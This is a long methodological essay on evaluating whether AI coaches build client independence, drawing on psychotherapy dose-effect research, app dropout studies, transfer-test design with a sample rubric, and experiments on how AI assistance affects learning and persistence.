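Psychotherapy researchers have argued since the 1990s about how attendance relates to improvement. In the dose-effect model, each session helps, though later sessions help less, so clients who attend more sessions should improve more. In the rival "good-enough level" model, clients stay until they feel well enough, so those who improve quickly leave early, and a long course of therapy is a sign of slow progress.

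*Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration* (Barkham, Connell and colleagues, 2006) reports a pattern that fits the second model. Among 1,472 clients who began therapy with scores in the clinical range, 88% of those who attended one session recovered, compared with 62% of those who attended twelve. Recovery meant moving into the normal range by more than measurement error could explain. The rate was probably lower at twelve sessions because clients whose problems were easier to treat had already left, not because therapy made the remaining clients worse.

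The correlation between number of sessions and recovery depends on which clients researchers count. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Good-Enough Level (GEL) Literature* (Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2021) pooled five studies with 46,921 clients and found no significant overall correlation. But the three studies restricted to planned endings had large negative correlations, from −0.58 to −0.91, while the two that included other endings had positive ones, 0.30 and 0.71. Most of these figures were calculated by grouping clients by number of sessions and comparing the groups' recovery rates, so the correlations look stronger than they would for individuals.

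The link between number of sessions and recovery can reverse when clients are grouped by whether their ending was planned. In an invented example, 100 clients leave after three sessions. Sixty have a planned ending, and 50 of them have recovered. The other 40 just stop coming, and 5 of them have recovered. Another 50 clients leave after twelve sessions. Of these, 45 have a planned ending, and 30 of them have recovered. The other 5 just stop coming, and none of them have recovered.

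| | Left after 3 sessions | Left after 12 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, planned endings only | 83% | 67% |
| Recovered, everyone | 55% | 60% |

Longer therapy looks worse in the first row and better in the second because dropouts are concentrated among the short stays. Real endings seem to follow this pattern. In *Termination of psychotherapy*, a systematic review, endings that client and therapist agreed on after a good outcome tended to come after more sessions than one-sided endings.

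A coaching company that reports better results among its heaviest users may only be showing that clients who dropped out used the coach very little. If the heaviest users do worst, they may be the clients who needed the most help. Neither correlation measures the effect of an extra hour of coaching. Payne, Stringer and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*, attribute the difficulty to selection, since people who need more of a treatment also tend to improve less. Randomly assigning the amount of treatment avoids this. Bone and colleagues describe a trial that assigned clients to 8 or 16 sessions. By session eight, clients assigned 8 sessions had improved more on a depression measure than those assigned 16. An agreed end date may have sped up their work, and most AI coaches don't have one.

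These studies measured symptoms, mostly while clients still had a therapist or were just finishing with one. A client of coach B who completes her race on the coach's plan will also feel that things are good enough and may well cancel her subscription. She then starts her next goal with an unaided score of 50, so leaving satisfied isn't enough to make her a graduate.

### Clients who come back

People also return after long absences. *I'll Be Back* (Lin, Althoff and Leskovec, 2018) analyzed 115 million entries that more than a million people made over 31 months in Argus, an app for logging exercise, weight, sleep and drinks. It divided each person's history into "lives", periods of activity separated by more than 30 days without an entry. People tended to finish a period in better shape than they started it. Those who mainly logged their weight, for example, were on average 7.5 kilograms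 lighter at their last entry than at their first.

Lin and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to leave once they have met their goal or come close. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred each person's goal from the activity that person logged most. Also, people who improve steadily will be at their best on their last day, whatever makes them leave. A measure built from these improvements helped predict who would leave soon, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it also included how often people logged each activity, so some of its accuracy may come from usage.

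Among users whose history with the app was long enough to include such a gap, more than 75% returned after over 30 days away, and 58% returned after over 90. Across all users, the average was 1.7 lives (separate periods of use), or 0.7 returns per user, so at most 70% can have come back. Probably far fewer did, since many of those who returned did so several times. Returning users made frequent and varied entries, as beginners do. They had usually regained weight, or were running and walking for less time than when they left.

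This relapse is a bad sign for independence, because it suggests that people made progress with the app and lost that progress after they stopped using it. But Lin and colleagues could observe relapse only in people who returned to the app. Anyone who kept the weight off had little reason to log their weight again, so the people who did best without the app may be missing from the data.

People can also return to an app for reasons that have nothing to do with it. *Long-term usage of a commercial mHealth app* (Lau, Mitchell and Faulkner, 2022) followed 41,207 Canadians who used Carrot Rewards, an app that gave small rewards for walking. Of those who went two or more weeks without recorded steps, 58% came back within the year. The median time to return was 11 weeks in British Columbia and 32 weeks in Newfoundland and Labrador, where winter lasts longer. An analyst who saw only the usage curves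 might have attributed the difference to some feature of the app.

Shorter gaps in use are even weaker evidence of success, because users often return. In *Long-Term Engagement With a Physical Activity App Among Gynecologic Cancer Survivors*, 248 of the 286 participants who stopped logging for a week or more started again. *Chatbot to Support the Mental Health Needs of Pregnant and Postpartum Women* reports a similar pattern for a chatbot, with 69 participants returning after at least a week away and 25 stopping for good.

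An evaluator therefore has to choose how long a client must go without using the coach before being counted as having left, and this cutoff should fit how often the client's goals need attention. Four weeks seems reasonable for someone who plans her training every Sunday, but it would wrongly count an executive who reviews his goals once a quarter as leaving four times a year. Results that change a lot when the cutoff moves from four weeks to eight don't deserve much trust.

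### When the app holds the habit in place

If an app prompts a behavior, the behavior may stop when the prompts do. Renfree, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Don't Kick the Habit*, interviewed 16 current or former users of Lift, a habit tracker later renamed Coach.me. Most said it had helped them change some of their behavior. They gave most of the credit to reminders and to streaks, which count how many days in a row a person has done something. One participant had prayed for about 340 days in a row and found the streak motivating.

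All 16 participants stopped using Lift, for a while or for good, and several then dropped the behaviors they had been tracking. One said that without it he would eat the chocolate biscuit and skip the gym. Renfree and colleagues explain this with the psychology of habits, which are learned links between a cue and an action. If someone learns to do five push-ups after brushing her teeth, the brushing can prompt her for the rest of her life, but a phone reminder prompts her only while the app keeps sending it. An earlier analysis of 115 habit apps, cited by Renfree and colleagues, had warned that reminders carried this risk. Streaks create a similar problem, because a person who exercises to keep a streak going may lose the motive when the streak disappears.

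The interviews don't establish how often this happens, or that losing the app was always the cause. Participants described holidays, house moves, new jobs and small children that disrupted both their habits and their use of Lift. One participant's habits failed first, and opening the app then became unpleasant. Still, several people thought that no longer using the app had itself done damage.

Other people seem to start doing for themselves what a device had been doing for them. In *Embodiment of Wearable Technology*, which followed 12 people for nine months, one man came to believe that he could judge his sleep without his tracker. Nobody seems to have checked whether he was right. Someone evaluating an AI coach can at least find out what prompts a client to review her week. If she does it over Sunday coffee, she will still have that prompt after she stops using the coach, which she wouldn't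 if she relied on the coach's Sunday notification.

### Four things to log

Session counts are more informative when the log also records who started each session, which step of goal self-management the client asked for help with, how long it had been since her last session, and whether she returned with an old problem or a new one.

| What to log | More consistent with growing independence | More consistent with reliance or dropout |
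|---|---|---|
| Who started the session | The client, with a particular question | The coach, through a notification |
| Step requested | Whole plans at first, single doubts later | The same step every week |
| Time between sessions | Gaps lengthen while her goals progress | Gaps lengthen and her goals stall |
| Reason for returning | A kind of problem she hasn't met before | A problem the coach has already solved for her |

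None of these signs is conclusive alone. A client who starts every session herself may be monitoring her own progress well, or she may be unable to decide anything without asking. Growing gaps between sessions are particularly weak evidence. Lin and colleagues found that people generally made fewer and less varied entries toward the end of a period of use, even if they later returned having lost their gains.

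Whether a client has brought a new problem depends on which step she needs help with, as well as on her goal. Suppose the half-marathon client returns in January to prepare for a full marathon. If she has drafted a schedule and wants to know how to eat during a three-hour run, her problem is new. If she asks the coach to plan the schedule by counting back from race day, as it did last time, she has the same problem as before despite the new goal, because she never learned to plan.

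A purpose-built coach can record times and notifications automatically, but a person or a model has to read each request to label the step it concerns. With a general assistant, someone must first pick out the coaching requests. Even a complete log from one assistant omits what the client asks another, so evaluators have to ask the client about that.

### Contacting the people who stopped

Once a client has been silent for longer than the cutoff, the evaluator contacts her and asks whether she still has the goal, why she stopped and who or what helps her now. The evaluator then measures her unaided score on the same scale as everyone else's. With those answers, the evaluator can classify her exit by going through these rules in order:

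1. She *switched* if another assistant or a human coach now does the same steps for her.
2. Her *circumstances changed* if the goal ended for reasons unrelated to the coaching, such as an injury or a canceled race.
3. She *graduated* if neither applies and her unaided score has risen to a level set in advance, say 60 out of 100.
4. Otherwise she *dropped out*.

Switching comes first because a client who has moved to another assistant hasn't stopped relying on AI, even if she scores 65 without it. The score in the third rule has to rise to 60 because a client who could already manage alone when she signed up didn't become independent through coaching. Her score matters more than her own explanation, since many people who got bored will say they had learned enough, and a few who are managing well will say they gave up.

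### Two coaches with the same usage curve

Suppose coaches A and B from the earlier example each enroll 1,000 clients who start with unaided scores below 60. Both have 700 clients left after two months, 450 after four and 300 after six. Their dashboards and their retention (the share of customers still using a product after a given time) are identical. At six months the evaluator contacts and scores all 2,000 people.

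| Status at six months | Coach A: clients | Coach A: average unaided score | Coach B: clients | Coach B: average unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated | 420 | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| Dropped out | 130 | 47 | 480 | 46 |
| Switched or circumstances changed | 150 | 55 | 150 | 55 |
| Still using the coach | 300 | 58 | 300 | 49 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 62 | 1,000 | 50 |

The control group scores 55 on the same date, so the independence gains are +7 and −5, as before. Among clients who left, graduates outnumber dropouts by more than three to one for coach A, but dropouts outnumber graduates by almost seven to one for coach B. The two coaches' graduates score about the same, 72 and 71, so a company that interviewed only graduates couldn't tell which kind of coach it had. Some graduates would have reached 60 without coaching, so counting graduates can't replace the comparison with the control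 group.

Clients join on different dates, so some will have been in the study for only two months when it ends. Survival analysis was designed for such data. It was originally used to estimate how many patients are still alive after a given time, and it includes each patient for as long as researchers observed them. Payne and colleagues describe a psychotherapy study that used the same method to measure how many sessions passed before patients improved. Coaching studies need to track graduation and dropout as separate outcomes, which statisticians call competing risks, because a client who drops out in March can't graduate from the same period of use in April.

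The calculation goes period by period. In each period, the share of all clients who graduate is

*share still using the coach at the start × share of those clients who graduate during the period*

and adding up the periods gives the total. Of coach A's clients, 120 of the original 1,000 graduate in the first two months, 180 of the remaining 700 in the next two, and 120 of the remaining 450 in the last two. The total is (1 × 0.12) + (0.70 × 180/700) + (0.45 × 120/450) = 0.42, or 42%. With complete data the evaluator could just count to 420. When some clients joined late, they contribute only to the periods in which someone observed them, and the same formula still works. The evaluator repeats it for dropout and for the other exits.

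A common mistake is to treat dropouts as clients the study lost track of. Under the standard survival formula, treating them this way assumes they would have graduated at the same rate as the clients who stayed. For coach A, the result would be 1 − (0.88 × 0.743 × 0.733), or 52%, which is ten points too high. The graduate count should also exclude anyone who returns within six months with an old problem.

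Reaching everyone is the hardest part, since people who quit in frustration rarely answer messages from the company they quit. Suppose 80% of coach B's graduates reply but only 25% of its dropouts do. The evaluator hears from 56 graduates and 120 dropouts, so graduates make up 32% of the replies but only 13% of the two groups. If the evaluator counts all the missing people first as dropouts and then as graduates, graduates' possible share ranges from 10% to 78%, which is too wide to be useful. Evaluators can reach more people by getting permission for follow-up when clients sign up and by paying them to take part.

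### What outages and holidays can reveal

A client's decision to stop using the coach is related to how well she is doing, but an outage takes the coach away from everyone at once. Suppose a server failure shuts down the half-marathon client's coach for nine days in week five of training. An evaluator can compare the runs clients completed and the plans they changed during those days with their own earlier activity, and with the activity of an unaffected coach's clients on the same dates.

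The coach's log is empty for those days, so this information has to come from running watches, calendars or a short survey afterward. Clients' first messages after service resumes are also useful. One client may report that she moved Thursday's run to Saturday, while another may ask what to do about the four runs she missed.

Short outages reveal very little about clients' independence, because for a few days clients can follow the last plan the coach gave them. Even coach B's clients might do fine. Nine days may be long enough to show whether clients monitor their progress and adjust, but they might not need to choose a new goal for months. Outages of a general assistant are even less informative, since clients can easily switch to another one.

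A permanent closure gives evaluators more time. Carrot Rewards shut down in June 2019 when its funding ran out, two years after the period that Lau and colleagues studied, and all its remaining users lost it at once. An evaluator with permission to contact them could have followed their walking for months. But users lost their reward points and step goals at the same time, so if they had walked less, the evaluator couldn't have told which of the two had kept them going.

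Holidays are more common but harder to interpret, because they interrupt the client's routine as well as her coaching. Some of the people Renfree and colleagues interviewed let their habits slip on holiday even though Lift was presumably still on their phones. Comparing clients with people who never had a coach helps. If both groups run a third less in August, the holiday probably explains the drop, but if coached clients run two-thirds less while the others run a third less, reliance on the coach becomes a more likely explanation. Planned withdrawal, in which the evaluator decides who loses the coach and for how long, gives a clearer answer than any of these chance interruptions.

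### When steady use is healthy

Continued use can be a good result too. According to *Why do we stop using health apps* (Baykoca, 2026), someone who opens an app only when symptoms get worse may be using it as intended. The client with type 1 diabetes might ignore her coach for a month, use it daily while she has the flu, and then ignore it again. The clients with ADHD might sensibly use theirs every morning for years.

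Steady use can also hide a lot of learning. A client might talk to her AI coach every Sunday for a year. In January the coach writes her running plan. By June she brings her own plan and asks what is wrong with it, and by December she manages her running alone and spends the session on a difficult project at work. She has one session a week throughout, so the change shows only in the record of what she asked the coach to do.

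Evaluators shouldn't set a target for usage tapering, because the easiest way to reduce use is to make the coach worse. Frequent crashes, for example, would make clients use it less.

The 300 clients each coach still has at six months should take the same unaided test as those who left. Coach A's remaining clients average 58 and coach B's 49, but neither average can be fairly compared with the control group's 55, because the fastest learners have already graduated and many discouraged clients have left. It would be fairer to match each remaining client with people in the control group who had similar starting scores and goals, although matching can't remove every difference between people who stay and people who leave.

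## Testing whether clients can manage a new goal without the coach

If the half-marathon client has to prepare for another half marathon without her AI coach, she can reuse the schedule it wrote last time and might score 80 without making any decisions about her training. A transfer test prevents this by giving her a goal the coaching never covered and checking whether she can manage it without the coach or any other AI. Psychotherapy researchers have used a similar test since the early 1990s.

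### How therapists test what patients can do for themselves

Cognitive therapy teaches depressed patients to question their negative thoughts and to plan activities that lift their mood. Patients are supposed to keep doing this after therapy ends. Several questionnaires are meant to measure whether they can, but *What Changes in Cognitive Therapy for Depression?* (Adler, Strunk and Fazio, 2014) points out that the questionnaires depend on patients' ability to judge how well they have mastered the skills.

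The Ways of Responding Scale, which Barber and DeRubeis published in 1992, has patients demonstrate the skill. It describes six stressful situations, such as being turned down for several jobs, and the gloomy thoughts a person might first have. The patient writes what she would think and do next. Raters split her answer into separate thoughts and code each as a positive or negative way of coping. Her score is the number of positives minus the number of negatives, so five positives and two negatives give a 3.

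Adler and colleagues gave the scale to 44 patients before and after 16 weeks of therapy. Scores rose, and patients whose scores rose more also had larger reductions in depression. In an earlier study they cite, the correlation between the two changes was 0.54. Neither result shows which change came first, since someone who feels less depressed will find it easier to write hopeful answers. Another 23 patients dropped out of Adler's study, so its results describe only those who stayed.

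The evidence on relapse is more useful because patients' skills were tested before the outcome. Strunk, Adler and Hollars (2013), in *Cognitive Therapy Skills Predict Cognitive Reactivity to Sad Mood Following Cognitive Therapy*, report that patients' competence in these skills had predicted their risk of relapse after successful therapy. One such study followed only 35 patients who had responded to treatment. Patients who write good answers may also differ from the others in ways that protect them regardless of their skills. Bruijniks, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *Skill Improvement Through Learning in Therapy (SKILT)*, wrote that it was still unknown whether acquiring the skills directly reduces depression. To find out, they planned a trial with 150 patients in which two groups would practice a skill and a third would only discuss their thoughts.

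Coaching evaluators can copy this approach, including the check against later events. If unaided scores are valid, clients who score well should do better with whatever goal they take up in the following six months. But the therapy scale measures what patients write they would do, and a client can write an excellent plan and never follow it, so a coaching test needs a real goal that takes weeks.

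### Choosing the goal, the date and the rules

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a protocol for measuring what people retain from using AI tools that help them judge whether claims are true. The protocol tests people on new claims after a delay, with a written rule about which resources they may use. Most of this carries over to coaching. As with any unaided score, clients may use their usual tools but not AI, so the rule mainly has to settle doubtful cases, such as AI-written summaries in search results. The rule has to be the same for everyone, because planning a month with web search requires different abilities from planning it from memory.

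The new goal can test near transfer, if it closely resembles the old one, or far transfer, if it hardly resembles it at all. For the half-marathon client, a 100-kilometer bike ride would test near transfer, because she again has to increase her training gradually toward a fixed date. Clearing out a spare room would test far transfer. A client who manages the ride but not the room has learned something about training, which may be all she wanted. Cash and colleagues found that gains from cognitive training are highly task specific, so evaluators should expect smaller effects on far goals and report near and far results separately.

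Timing affects the result too. A client tested on the day she loses the coach may still be relying on its last plan, as she might in a short outage. A test some weeks later is better evidence of a lasting change. Testing at two weeks and again at three months would also show whether clients recover as they get used to managing alone. The results are harder to interpret if clients keep using the coach between the two tests, which is one reason to withdraw it at random.

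Clients who take the test both before and after coaching need two versions of equal difficulty, known as parallel forms. Bruijniks and colleagues use three of the therapy scenarios before treatment and three different ones afterward. Because equal difficulty is hard to guarantee, half the clients should get version 1 first and the other half version 2. If everyone took them in the same order and version 2 were six points easier, every client's improvement would look six points larger than it was. This wouldn't change the independence gain, since the control group would get the same six points, but it would inflate the count of graduates, because some clients would pass 60 only because the test was easier.

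Measuring an assistance gap also requires a score with the coach. If every client takes the assisted test first, practice and tiredness will affect the unaided score. Trattner avoids this by randomizing who has the tool at a given moment. A coaching evaluator can do the same, or randomize which test comes first.

### A sample task and how to mark it

The following test takes four weeks. Coached clients and the control group receive identical instructions:

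*Choose something you want to finish, or be able to do, four weeks from today. It must have nothing to do with the goals you have worked on this year. Assume you have three hours a week for it. Write down the goal, one alternative you considered, and your plan. Then carry out the plan and keep whatever records you find useful.*

1. On day 1 the client has an hour, under supervision, to choose the goal and write the plan.
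2. For two weeks she works on it. The evaluator sends no reminders, because a reminder would do part of the monitoring for her.
3. On day 15 she explains, again under supervision, how things have gone so far. She then rewrites the plan on the assumption that she will lose the next seven days to flu. Everyone gets this setback, since a client whose plan goes smoothly would otherwise have nothing to adjust.
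4. She then goes back to her real plan, and on day 28 she hands in her records.

| Step | What earns the points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | A stranger could tell whether she met the goal | 10 |
| | The goal fits into 12 hours | 10 |
| | She gives a reason for preferring it to the alternative | 5 |
| Planning | The tasks are in a workable order, with dates | 10 |
| | The time estimates are realistic | 10 |
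| | She names a likely obstacle and a response to it | 5 |
| Monitoring | She checks progress every week | 10 |
| | She compares progress with the plan | 10 |
| | She notices a delay within a week | 5 |
| Adjusting | She explains what went differently and why | 10 |
| | The new plan fits the time left | 10 |
| | She decides what to give up first, or gives a good reason to drop the goal | 5 |

Suppose the half-marathon client decides to clear and paint her spare room before her sister visits. The goal is easy to check (10), and she explains why she preferred it to learning some Italian (5), but the goal is too big for 12 hours (6). Her tasks are in a sensible order (9). She allows one evening for two coats of paint (4) and mentions no obstacles (0). She checks her progress in only two of the four weeks (5), compares it loosely with the plan (6) and is slow to notice she is behind (2). On day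 15 she explains the delay only by saying she was busy (3), but she drops the painting so that everything else fits (8 and 4). Her total is 62.

An assistant first removes names, dates and any mention of coaching from each client's test. Two raters should then mark the test independently, without knowing whether the client had a coach or whether this is her first or second test. If their marks differ by more than 10 points, a third rater marks it too. Coached clients may still write in the coach's style, so the raters should also guess whether each client had a coach. If they guess right much more often than chance, their marks may partly reflect what they expect coaching to do.

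Persistence needs its own score, because a client who plans well and quits after three days might get the same total score as one who plans badly and keeps going all month, even though they need different help. One simple measure is the number of weeks, from 0 to 4, in which the client did some work toward the goal. Some goals deserve to be dropped, so if a client stopped for a reason the raters accept, the evaluator should record a deliberate stop instead of counting the remaining weeks as failures.

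### What happened when people lost an AI assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, measured both ability and persistence. In its first experiment, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems online. The researchers randomly gave 191 of them a GPT-5 assistant for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem.

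On those last three problems, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had removed everyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass that check by copying the assistant's answers. That rule and a simple attention check together removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the control group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with.

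This flaw could account for the entire gap. If none of the removed participants would have solved any of the last three problems, the averages across all original participants would be 55% with AI and 54% without. That is the extreme assumption, but people who can't solve three of 12 problems probably wouldn't have solved many of the last three.

Liu and colleagues pointed out the problem and designed a second experiment, with 667 people, to avoid it. Everyone first tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers removed only those who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This time they removed similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. The controls also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and it disappeared before the test, as the assistant did. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the controls 77%. Skipping rates were 10% and 7%,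 a difference that could be due to chance.

So the best estimate for fractions is a loss of about 6 percentage points, roughly a third of the first experiment's estimate. This figure mixes ability with persistence because skipped problems counted as wrong. Among problems people attempted, the AI group solved about 79% and the controls about 83%, so most of the loss came from wrong answers and perhaps 2 of the 6 points from extra skipping.

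A third experiment tested reading comprehension, with a final sample of 168 people. The AI group solved 76% of the test questions and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%. The evidence that AI help makes people give up sooner is therefore clearest in reading and uncertain in fractions.

At the end of the second experiment, participants in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

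| | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the assistant | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers. But people chose how to use the assistant, so this pattern doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The 37 who ignored it solved fractions alone, essentially as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher. They were probably more able or more diligent from the start, though with only 37 people, chance may have contributed. Those who asked for answers could likewise have been less able or less diligent from the start, which would have lowered their scores. The usage groups had similar scores on the opening problems, but three easy problems allow only four possible scores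 and would miss many differences.

In both fraction experiments, the first of the three test problems was identical to one from the practice stage. Someone who had worked it out by hand a few minutes earlier had an advantage over someone who had copied the answer, even if the two were equally good at fractions. The other two problems were new but very similar to the practice problems, and nobody took the test again a day or a month later.

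### Getting answers on demand

In a randomized study comparing kinds of help, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani trained more than 200 chess-club students for 12 weeks on an app they had built. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, every student received automatic alerts when a position contained an important opportunity, followed by feedback on the move they chose. Students in one of the two groups also had a button that revealed the best move.

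When tested without AI, students who had a button for requesting AI help during training had improved by 30% and the others by 64%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference remained in tests some weeks after training. Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that use of the button grew from about 5 requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last, although students knew it was bad for their learning. Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. Part of the gap may therefore come from less practice. A coaching client who finds her own progress less satisfying may also do less.

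The harm came mostly from requests about positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Requests about trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. Students chose when to press the button, so this finding is less certain than the main result. If it holds for coaching, the half-marathon client would lose most when her coach takes over a decision she could have made with some effort, such as what to do about her missed Thursdays. A coach that only pointed out her pattern of missed Thursdays would resemble the chess alerts.

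Both groups improved, but neither trained without AI, so the study can't establish that the button left students worse off than having no app at all. Applied to coaching, this design would compare two coaches without showing how much independence clients gained from either.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) included a group without AI. The 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with simulated AI help available to some of them, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. The researchers randomly set the deduction to be small or large. People with the small deduction asked for help about twice as often as people with the large one.

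By the end, the group without AI had improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, the high-price group by 1.66 and the low-price group by 1.32. This order is consistent with easy help slowing learning, but the difference between the no-AI and low-price groups was significant only by a lenient standard, a one-sided test at the 10% level. Accuracy did not differ, but the low-price group was slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for the group without AI. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, which would have diluted any effect.

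Two other findings from the puzzles are relevant to coaching, although neither comes from random assignment. Performance with AI help was too high an estimate of how well the same people later did alone, much as coach B's 85 would be. People who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help also improved more, while the number of requests was not clearly related to improvement after Wu and colleagues adjusted for this effort and for initial ability. An evaluator might therefore learn more from whether a client drafts a plan before opening the coach than from how often she opens it.

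### When the benefit carries over

An experiment in Argentina found that having an AI assistant for a task did not harm people's performance when they then answered questions about it without AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem and an email from an imaginary boss. Participants had to study several sources, diagnose the problem and write a reply, and some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterward, everyone answered questions about the cause of the problem and the details of the case, without AI.

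The assistant improved replies by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among those with more. In the follow-up without AI, the less educated group still scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar people who had never had the assistant. The more educated group's advantage was small and could be due to chance. Follow-up scores were substantially higher only among people who used AI heavily and also made a sustained effort of their own, though participants chose how hard to work.

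The follow-up was about the same business case, so it measured what people had understood and remembered about that case. A transfer test would have had them solve a different company's problem. Similarly, if a coach explains that the half-marathon client's shins hurt because she increased her distance too fast, she may well remember that next year, but that doesn't mean she could work out the cause of an unfamiliar problem by herself.

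The experiment closest to coaching in its subject had no unaided test. Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, randomly assigned 267 people to prepare for a negotiation, such as asking for a raise, with a purpose-built AI coach called Trucey, with ChatGPT or with a written handbook. The handbook raised people's sense of empowerment by 0.26 points, compared with 0.04 for either AI. Trucey reduced fear the most, by 0.19 points, while fear rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. But participants didn't then have to negotiate, and a client who feels less afraid may ask for a raise sooner but still ask badly. A role-play with a trained actor, scored by blinded raters, would have measured how well participants could negotiate unaided.

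The handbook is still a useful idea for a comparison group. Trattner recommends comparing AI help with both an unrelated activity and practice without AI. If coach A's clients score 62, people given nothing score 55 and people given a planning workbook score 64, the coach's clients learned something, but the workbook group learned more.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Task | Help | Compared with | Unaided test | Result |
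|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, second experiment | Full answers on request | No AI | At once; two of three problems new | 6 points lower |
| Chess | Best move on request, plus alerts | Alerts only | After training and weeks later | Less than half the improvement |
| Logic puzzles | One position per request, at a price | No AI | After a short break; new puzzles | Slower with cheap help; equally accurate |
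| Business case | General assistant | No AI | At once; same case | No harm; small gain for the less educated |

The tasks differ in what AI help replaces. With fractions, chess and puzzles, each problem is practice for the next, so people lose some practice whenever they copy an answer. The business case was a single task, and an assistant that explained the case could directly help people answer questions about it. Coaching includes both kinds of task. People get better at weekly planning by repeating it, but a coach can simply tell a client the facts about her shins.

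Incentives may also have mattered. The Argentine participants could earn up to about $18 depending on how well they did, including in the follow-up. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same whatever they answered, so nobody lost money by giving up. Skipping therefore measured willingness to try without the influence of pay, but people may try harder when the result matters to them, as it usually does with their own goals.

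The studies also use different comparison groups. The chess result is the largest, but it compares two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show how much students would have improved without AI. The chess study is the only one here that retested people weeks later, so it provides the only evidence that such differences last.

Results from other experiments are also mixed. Trattner describes one on a changing decision task in which AI help improved immediate performance but had no detectable effect afterward. In the experiment with high-school students mentioned earlier, a version of the tutor that guided students without giving them the answers avoided most of the harm.

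### From fractions and chess to a person's own goals

None of these experiments tested whether people could manage their own goals, because researchers supplied every problem and participants never had to decide what was worth doing. Fraction problems have correct answers and chess positions usually have a best move, but a plan for the next six months has neither, and the client may not learn for weeks whether it was any good.

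People are also more motivated by their own goals. Someone who has wanted to run a half marathon for years will probably persist longer than someone paid a few dollars to do fractions, and highly motivated chess students lost less from having the button. Even coach B's clients have to do the running themselves, so they keep practicing part of the work. But coaching lasts for months, and the losses could grow if clients ask for more help over time, as the chess students did.

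The finding that people learn less about a step when someone else does it for them probably carries over from fractions to AI coaching, since it fits the chess result and, more weakly, the puzzles. This is reason enough to test a coach that writes its clients' plans, even if the clients are doing very well with it. But it would be wrong to predict from the fractions result that they will lose 6 points.

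### How a transfer test can go wrong

If the task is too easy, nearly everyone gets close to full marks and the test can't distinguish the groups, which is called a ceiling effect. The reading questions came close to this, with controls solving 89%. An evaluator should first try the task on people without a coach and adjust the difficulty until they average about half the points, so scores can move in either direction.

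Secret use of AI is a bigger threat, because it can reverse the result. Suppose a fifth of coach B's clients secretly consult the coach during the test and score 85, while the rest score 50. The average becomes 57. If the control group averages 55, coach B appears to have an independence gain of +2 instead of −5. Coached clients are the most likely to cheat, since they already have the habit and the account. The sample task's two writing sessions are supervised because a promise not to use AI isn't enough. For the weeks in between, the evaluator can ask each client to explain, without notes, why she made a particular change. Asking clients afterward whether they used AI, with a guarantee that honesty won't affect payment, would reveal some of the remaining cheating.

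Taking the coach away by surprise creates a different problem, because a client who loses it halfway through a task may do badly out of irritation. Her score would then look like a loss of ability. Liu and colleagues told the AI group at the start that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not when. They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked examples and then removed it. This was a sensible precaution, though losing a few examples is very different from losing GPT-5. In a coaching test, clients should know the date weeks ahead but not the task, or they could ask the coach for a plan.

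A coach can also teach to the test. If its developer knows the marking scheme above, the coach can train clients to name an obstacle in every plan, which earns five points even if they don't mean it. Their scores would rise without their getting any better at dealing with obstacles. Evaluators can keep the exact tasks and marking scheme from developers, change the tasks between rounds and include far goals that no one could rehearse for. They can also check whether clients who named an obstacle used their planned response when it arose.

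## Designing the comparison: control groups, withdrawal and follow-up

Transfer test scores mean little without scores from a comparison group of similar people who had no coach, or a different kind of help, over the same months. Random assignment is the best way to form this group, because the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, such as motivation to change. The evaluator still has to decide what the comparison group gets, how long the coaching lasts, how it ends and when to test everyone.

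### What the control group gets

Comparing coached clients with a control group that has no coach measures the gain in independence directly. But people who join a coaching trial usually want a coach, and those assigned to the control group may be disappointed. *Assessment of the Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Tailored Web- and Text-Based Smoking Cessation Support*, the protocol for a trial of digital help for smokers, lists this as a drawback of randomizing individuals. If disappointed controls put less effort into their goals, the coach will look more effective than it is.

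Promising controls the coach later, by putting them on a waiting list, reduces their disappointment. But some may put off their goals until then, which again makes the coach look more effective than it is, and once they have the coach, no uncoached group is left. In *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) gave their waiting-list group human coaches after a month, so they had no uncoached group at the last measurement, five weeks later. To measure an independence gain, the wait has to last until the final test.

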